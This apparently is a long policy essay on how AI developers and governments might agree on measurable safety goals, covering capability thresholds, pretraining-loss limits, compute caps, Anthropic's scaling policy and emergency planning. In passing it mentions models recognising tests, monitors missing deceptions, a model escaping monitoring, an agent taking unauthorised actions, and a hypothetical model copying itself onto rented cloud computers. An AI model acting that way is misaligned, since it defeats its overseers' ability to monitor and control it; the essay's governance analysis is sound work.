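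Larger trials would narrow the interval, but other problems are growing. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, judged that evaluations of AI abilities were "not on track" for the role governments and companies expected them to play. METR, a research group that tests AI models, has found that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026).

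The companies have not agreed on thresholds either. Mengesha and colleagues found that the published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. They want governments to harmonise, verify and enforce the thresholds, because commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint. Shared wording would help less than a shared test, since two companies can adopt the same sentence about biological weapons and check it with very different experiments. Each company's thresholds also depend partly on what its rivals do. According to Mengesha, Anthropic has said it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them.

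A company may release a model even after it has clearly crossed a safety threshold. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but it still planned to release the model broadly. At first, it would limit only the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That may have been a sensible compromise, but it means the parties must agree on what crossing a threshold requires as well as where the threshold lies.

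Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block an AI model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Officials can count deaths after an accident, but before a release they would have to forecast them, and the company would have a strong incentive to dispute the forecast.

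### How well a model predicts text

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a number from the training process. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token. Its pretraining loss is the average over many tokens it has not seen before, and better models have lower losses. Perplexity is e raised to the pretraining loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

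Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that perplexity could let developers compare models and set shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's figures as a first step. He expects new transformative abilities when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70. His main proposal, quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

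This candidate comes closest to an agreed objective because it pairs a number with a condition for exceeding it. The condition is harder to measure, since a company can't count the deceptions its new monitor misses.

The developers would also have to agree quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A company would have needed 11 months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, but would need less than seven weeks at the recent one. Radar Digital reports that METR found no equivalent acceleration in what the models could do, so a given fall in loss may no longer indicate the same gain in capability.

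Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If the first company splits the passage into 130 tokens, its average loss per token is 1.00. If the second splits it into 195, its average is 0.67, and it appears to have passed a limit that the first is far from reaching. Measuring loss per word on a shared set of texts would solve most of this problem, and the AI Futures Project thinks a third party could assemble the texts fairly easily.

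A bigger weakness is that pretraining loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of ability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. A cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

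Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite, and it would never fall below the limit however capable it was. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler ones probably exist. A company might also have good technical reasons for a training change that made its loss look worse, and then nobody could be certain whether it had cheated.

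Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms during the limit and use them all at once when it ended. They still favour the idea because the delay would give more time and a flawed first standard could be improved later. They would want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, but Pachocki did not name one.

According to Radar Digital, Kaplan prefers to combine measures of what the finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI does itself. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. A combined measure would be harder to get round than a single number, since a company that moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning would still see its abilities score rise. But the companies would have to agree on how much each measure counts, and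 outsiders would find it harder to tell whether anyone had broken the agreement. Within two weeks, the chief scientists of two leading companies had published figures they normally keep secret but had not settled on the same goal.

### Counting steps instead of results

A goal can also be an action, such as hiring an auditor by the end of December, which the six signatories of the White House accord have promised to do. Such goals easily pass the first two tests. Companies accept them because they cost little, and a reporter can check them with a phone call. They do badly on the third test, because a company can hire an auditor and ignore the findings.

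Steps may be worth more if they produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats California's law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The law lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose their reasoning, and it gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI does, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents.

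The last of these could become a target. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power for research to make models more capable, and that independent auditors check companies' reports of how they use it. In their worked example, that research starts at 64 per cent. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by about a year. The percentage can be measured, but someone has to decide which work it covers. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and a company near its cap would call it safety research. Larsen and Dean concede that the basic audit would not withstand determined cheating, though they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

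| Candidate | Do the main parties accept it? | Can outsiders check it? | How a company could meet it without being safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, but lawmakers use different lines | Fairly easily | Use better algorithms |
| Capability thresholds | Each company has its own | With difficulty | Run weak or inconclusive tests |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI's chief scientist favours it, Anthropic's has doubts | Yes, with shared texts and auditors | Rely on reinforcement learning |
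| Share of compute for capabilities research | An outside proposal | Only with strict audits | Relabel the research |
| Auditor hired by a date | Yes, six companies | Easily | Ignore the auditor |

Companies have most readily accepted the goals that constrain them least. This is the problem of V in the attrition game again, because a goal that would slow companies down would also put the first one to accept it at a disadvantage.

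### Ten students and a threshold

A number might still help if everyone believed that real danger began there. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, studied this with a game about climate change. They put 400 German students into groups of ten and gave each student 20 chips to keep or put into a common pool. Ten of a student's chips cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, every member lost €15. The students could first propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

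When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, their groups usually avoided the loss. If nine students each give 15 chips, the tenth can reach the threshold by giving 15 too. This costs €6 and prevents a loss of €15, so a purely selfish player who trusts the others will contribute. Students also cooperated when they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

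Cooperation collapsed when Barrett and Dannenberg made the threshold uncertain, with any number from 100 to 200 equally likely. Within that range, one more chip cuts the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the student who gives it. With the 5 cents from the pool, that student gets back 20 cents for a chip that costs €1, while the whole group gets €2. Everyone would be better off if all the students gave everything, but each does better by holding back.

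The same calculation shows how precisely people need to know the threshold. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of R chips, an expensive chip is worth giving for selfish reasons only if

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means that R can be no more than about 16. In a second paper, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that behaviour did change sharply at a dividing line. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide.

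Mengesha applies this work to AI and argues that developers who disagree about where unacceptable risk begins will invest too little in preventing it. Mengesha also summarizes the work as showing that cooperation collapses when the consequences of crossing the threshold are uncertain, but in the 2012 experiment only uncertainty about the threshold's location had that effect. This suggests that experts may still be able to act together if they disagree about whether an AI accident would kill thousands or billions, but that cooperation may collapse if they disagree about which model would cause it.

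In some ways, cooperation was easier in the experiments than it would be in the real world. The students knew that a threshold existed and how likely each position was, and nobody can give odds like that for AI. They all had the same costs and losses, and nobody won a prize for going furthest, as the leader of an AI race might. In other ways, cooperation was harder. The students played for a few euros and could not punish one another, while governments deal with each other for decades and can inspect, trade and threaten. The ozone negotiators did not know an exact danger point, but they had substitutes for CFCs and restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty, and they reached agreement. The experiments are therefore better evidence about why voluntary restraint fails than about whether a treaty with penalties would fail.

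The experiments also show why agreeing on a number is not enough. In the game, the threshold was real, and everyone lost money at once if the group missed it. People choose limits such as 10²⁶ operations or a loss of 0.70, and a company that crosses one may face no consequences. A company that doubts that danger begins there has no selfish reason to stop. Barrett and Dannenberg offered their results as an explanation for why governments have agreed on a limit to warming but not cut emissions enough to respect it. A chosen limit would need inspections and penalties to motivate companies as fear of the threshold motivated players in the laboratory.

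### The switch to new encryption

Computer security usually has no end point, but one part of it has a measurable goal. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, and the goal is to replace that encryption. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first replacements in 2024, after a competition of about eight years. An organisation can list its systems and record which ones have switched, and an outsider can connect to a website and check whether it offers the new method. Until recently, the goal's weakness was its 2035 deadline, which officials had chosen and could move.

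On 2 December 2026 the US government urged organisations to speed up the switch to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but they set no date. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI gave part of the reason for the urgency in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption now in use. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards. Both companies moved the switch of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems to finish earlier.

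Nobody had been harmed, but the discovery was a surprise, like Sputnik. The case shows that a shock is much easier to act on when the goal already exists, but not that a countable goal can speed people up without a shock. The companies did not have to argue about what to do, because the standards were ready. Neither gained anything by waiting for the other, because each protects its own systems by switching. Y2K had the same structure. It is unclear how fast the companies reacted, because they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. They have announced a deadline but have not yet met it.

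The number of systems switched is also only a stand-in for security. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview in July to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was still a candidate for adoption, so no working system was affected. If organisations had already adopted it, they could have switched every system and been less safe than they thought. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because people are still choosing the replacements and can drop the weak ones.

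Companies that discovered a similar flaw in their methods for monitoring AI models would be in a much worse position, because there is no tested replacement to switch to. They could still agree within days that the flaw was serious, as Anthropic and OpenAI did about encryption.

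## What could take the place of a disaster?

Governments and companies can prepare a response before they need it, as they did with the new encryption standards, and people who want AI rules have proposed several ways to do so. Each would have some of the effects of a disaster, by drawing attention to the problem, giving people more to lose from deadlock, or putting decisions in fewer hands.

### If a model can do X

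A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that requires a stated action once it is met. AI companies use triggers in what they call if-then commitments, which say that if a model can do X, the developer must do Y. Their main advantage is that they make bargaining easier. Before anyone knows whose model will meet the condition first, no company can be sure that the rule will hurt it more than it hurts its rivals, so V in the attrition game is smaller than it will be later. A trigger can also settle in advance who has the authority to act.

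The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that each would require. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and other companies would copy the policy. It also hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time models reached the highest levels.

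Part of this happened. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards, mainly filters to stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It did this as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy, and California and New York now require large developers to publish such a policy. So a trigger can produce action before an accident, at least when the action is cheap. Anthropic says these safeguards came at a reasonable cost.

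### Who can rewrite a trigger?

Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy, five of them in 2026. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. The next version, issued that October, extended the interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush, according to Anthropic's (2026) record of changes. The same version stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the month the stricter safeguards took effect, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

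The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it no longer promised to do the second alone. It gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which no longer showed that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
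- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favoured growth and competition over safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security against theft by governments "currently not possible".

Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose. That is a fair point, and publishing the reasons was better than quietly ignoring the rule. But the company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, and it found that it could not make a strong case to outsiders when it was unsure whether a model had crossed one.

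The promise to pause had also been weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. It had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would do a company 50 units of harm, openly breaking its promise to pause would do 80 through lost trust, and rewriting the promise beforehand would do 20. The company would rather pause than break its promise, but it would rather rewrite the promise than do either. A trigger therefore binds a company only if the required action would harm it less than the least harmful way to avoid that action.

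The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fits this reasoning. It commits the company to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and no competitor will soon catch up, so it would lose relatively little by stopping. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its own is safe and Anthropic can't yet match them, so it would be stopping to meet a standard that its rivals already met. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic makes no commitment to delay, although it says it would strongly consider a pause.

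Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Some changes have tightened the system. Since April 2026, for example, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. But nobody outside Anthropic's structure can stop it from changing a threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to adjust a threshold or find a way round it when a seemingly harmless model crosses it. He also expects them to act when a model is obviously dangerous but has not crossed a threshold, so he no longer takes the documents literally.

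Shared triggers for pausing would reduce what a developer loses by stopping. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a five-step scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and one whose model fails pauses the related work. The others are told and pause similar work. Researchers then study the ability and put safeguards in place, and everyone resumes only after meeting a safety threshold. The leading developers do not seem to have tried the full scheme. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June that a credible slowdown would need several laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. The company added that a training run is far easier for companies to hide than a missile silo is for governments.

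A government could determine when the trigger for action has been met. Under President Trump's June order, federal agencies are to use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). Agencies, rather than companies, would then do the measuring and set the threshold. But companies can still choose whether to give officials early access.

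### One trigger from start to finish

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how long each step can take. The worry is that AI systems will speed up the development of better AI systems until people can no longer keep track. Either of two conditions meets the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at double the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. For the second condition, automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

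Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. If progress used to multiply the effective scale of models by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July, a week before the date the table counts from.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models in Anthropic's next risk report | 0 |
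| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report and puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 | 30 |
| 2 November | It tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold | 110 |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed it | 113 |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, judging by what it expects of future models | 118 |
| 30 November | It delays its next frontier model by at least six weeks and pauses the general release of new ones | 138 |

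Measurement took most of the time. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is so close to 2 that whether the threshold had been crossed is a matter of judgement, and most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by July. On 6 November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra worked from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy, without seeing the unredacted evidence.

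Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. METR had wide access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review of a different risk, discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR has criticised the company under such terms, so these reviews can still have value, but the company controls how much of the evidence the public sees.

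The decision came five days after METR's review, and Anthropic made it public in an amended share prospectus. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

The action is the hardest step to identify. At this threshold the policy calls for ambitious security research, central records of all important AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and better internal attempts to break the safeguards. Much of that work had begun months earlier. One new duty is an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. The company has a week to share a report after sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so this step should take about 37 days. The six-week delay came 20 days after the announcement, and Amodei could extend it in January if he was dissatisfied with progress, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces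 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The threshold may have influenced him, but the policy requires a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

An accident prompted faster action. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2 September 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had reported in late July, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions. People can see that an accident has happened, but they have to infer a change in the rate of progress from data that arrive late.

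A trigger can allow for slow measurement by sitting well below the danger point. If the whole process takes T days and a model's dangerous ability multiplies by g each year, the threshold should be no higher than

danger level ÷ g^(T/365).

To leave 138 days before an ability reaches the dangerous level, the threshold should be about 66 per cent of that level if the ability triples every year, and about 42 per cent if it grows tenfold. Anthropic's first policy included a similar margin, a sixfold gap in scale. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because researchers could not predict with confidence how large the margin needed to be.

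The "then" half of an if-then promise needs checking too. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it had not noticed at the time. Anthropic had met the condition and ordered the safeguard, but part of it was missing.

### Treaty texts prepared in advance

Diplomats can draft an agreement before their governments want one. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, the gases that had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators. An American-led draft had existed for years, so governments could move fairly quickly once their positions aligned. Chatham House wants diplomats to draft an agreement on AI in advance too.

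Under one proposal, governments would settle the scope, main obligations and wording of an agreement in advance. They would write it in modules, so that after an attack with an AI-designed virus they could adopt only the part on biological weapons. Existing bodies would enforce the agreement. Governments would also agree on red lines, and crossing one would trigger a prepared procedure, such as compulsory reporting of the threat. International organisations could write some procedures without waiting for a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to cover financial shocks caused by AI.

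Drafts prepared in advance save time after a shock, as the IAEA's guidelines did after Chernobyl, but they do less to settle disagreements over who gives something up. Chatham House suggests leaving enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments come to approve the text. That would make drafting easier, but negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement also left their hardest bargain to a later annex, and countries still can't sign the agreement. If a treaty takes 41 months and drafting takes ten of them, a perfect draft still leaves 31 months of bargaining. Chatham House accepts that the use of any draft will depend on political will at the time.

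Modest communication arrangements need less of that will. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) mentions that the White House has taken steps to create a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This hotline would help the two governments understand an accident sooner, though neither has promised to act after a call.

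### Planning for an emergency

Mengesha and colleagues consider a case in which an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let officials shut the computers down. Officials who first ask these questions during the emergency would lose days finding out who can approve a response. Planning can give them the clear authority that a disaster sometimes creates, but it cannot make people care about the problem.

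Governments usually plan by ranking risks and preparing for the worst of the likely ones. Britain ranked pandemic influenza first on its risk register from 2008 to 2020, and its preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues propose listing capabilities that would help in many different emergencies. For each class of threat, they chose scenarios to cover all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone caused the harm on purpose. They then asked whether each government capability, such as containing a model that companies have already deployed, would apply in each scenario, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

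The researchers concluded that in most cases officials could not use a capability in time without preparing it first. Existing institutions could handle parts of a biological attack or a cyberattack, but they were much less ready for a loss of control over AI. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of the 12. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of having each one ready, independently of the others, its chance of having all 12 ready would be only 28 per cent.

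In this small pilot, the researchers themselves rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they treat the rankings as tentative. Mobilising institutions and coordinating internationally ranked near the top under almost every strategy they tried, which may be the more useful result. If larger studies agree, governments could start on both before settling how likely a catastrophe is. But the ranking changed when the researchers counted only decisive measures. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, and containing deployed models in 32 per cent. A government that runs excellent coordination exercises may therefore still lack the means to stop a catastrophe.

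### Showing people the danger

Demonstrating what an AI model can do might create a shared belief without anyone being harmed, as setting computer clocks forward helped to do before Y2K. In June, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had upended cybersecurity and proved that AI models were tools of national strategic importance. He also wrote that many policymakers were becoming more open to action. Trump signed his order on testing advanced models that month, which fits this explanation, but it is only one case.

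A demonstration works best when ordinary officials can see the result for themselves. Biological risk is harder to show, because nobody can responsibly demonstrate a working weapon, and the milder tests gave Anthropic ambiguous results. Companies also have an interest in alarming results, since a model that frightens a minister may impress customers and investors. A government institute that ran the same test on every company's model would have less to gain from such results.

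Repeated warnings can also reduce trust in experts. Suppose a minister thinks a group of experts is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Half of a reliable group's warnings precede real harm, compared with only 5 per cent of an unreliable group's. After three warnings and no harm, the minister should put the chance that the group is reliable at about 13 per cent. This calculation is unfair to experts whose warnings led people to prevent the harm, as Y2K's reputation shows. Experts can limit the loss of trust by saying before a test what result would reassure them, so that officials know it could end without a warning. They could also ask for steps that officials can reverse, such as storing a vaccine before deciding whether to use it.

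### Dates that are hard to move

A fixed date can discourage waiting, as it did with Y2K, and AI companies have begun to set their own deadlines. In February, Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal system that could find ways round its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished on 6 October, 87 days early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was better than most because it had a deadline and a standard that Anthropic could fail to meet. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and it calls such targets public goals, not hard commitments. It has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), but it could postpone that date with little consequence.

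Legislators can set a deadline and decide in advance what happens if it is missed. In 1984 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed the final deadline, a ban on putting the remaining untreated waste into landfills would take effect automatically. Industry, which might otherwise have gained from delay, then had a reason to want the rules finished, and the agency issued the last set in May 1990, the month of the deadline. An AI law could, for instance, bar the release of models above a certain level from a certain date unless a regulator had approved a safety standard.

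This device moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, because legislators have to pass the default first, and companies that expect to lose from it will resist. Congress could also repeal or postpone it later, but the side that wanted delay would then have to win a majority instead of just blocking one. Alesina and Drazen's warning applies here too, since some parties may hold out until the last day.

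### Powers held in reserve

Many people agree that governments should understand AI better but disagree about what governments should require. Winter and Bullock (2026) try to use that agreement in *Radical Optionality*, which proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Their proposals include powers to collect information from developers, protection for whistleblowers, staff who can test models before release, secure channels between allied governments, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. They argue that taxpayers would bear most of the cost and that these measures would hardly slow AI companies.

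An agency has to prepare before an accident because it cannot hire experts, obtain security clearances and learn how to test models in the month after one. In the earlier example with harm three years away, a 22-month response had a 39 per cent chance of arriving in time, and a five-month response had 86 per cent. Staff and powers that already exist could account for much of that difference. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* takes a much darker view of the future but reaches a similar conclusion. It calls for an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development if people decide to, and says this should be uncontroversial even among those who don't want a halt.

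Winter and Bullock accept that optimists and pessimists may disagree about how to use the new abilities. That makes the proposal easier to adopt, since V is small when nobody has to give up much, but it postpones the dispute that has held up Congress. A ready agency might sit idle while the politicians who direct it argue. It could also do harm if legislators treated it as a reason not to pass a law. Suppose they would otherwise have acted within 22 months, and now rely on an agency that could act in five but might not act at all. In the three-year example, relying on the agency is better only if it has more than a 45 per cent chance of acting.

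That chance depends on who controls it. A reader of AI Frontiers, a newsletter in which Bullock summarised the idea, objected that the US Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has handled much technology regulation. The president can now dismiss its leaders at will, and the reader doubted that such an agency could keep expert staff or test unwelcome ideas. The June ban on foreign users of Anthropic's models raises the opposite worry, that a government will use a power it already has too freely.

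To keep emergency powers from going unused, Chatham House proposes that they start automatically under conditions written in advance, with courts and transparency rules to prevent abuse. Officials could then demand data or impose temporary restrictions without first winning an argument about whether to act. They would still have to establish that a model had met the condition. Anthropic took 118 days to do that for its own threshold, even with full access to the data.
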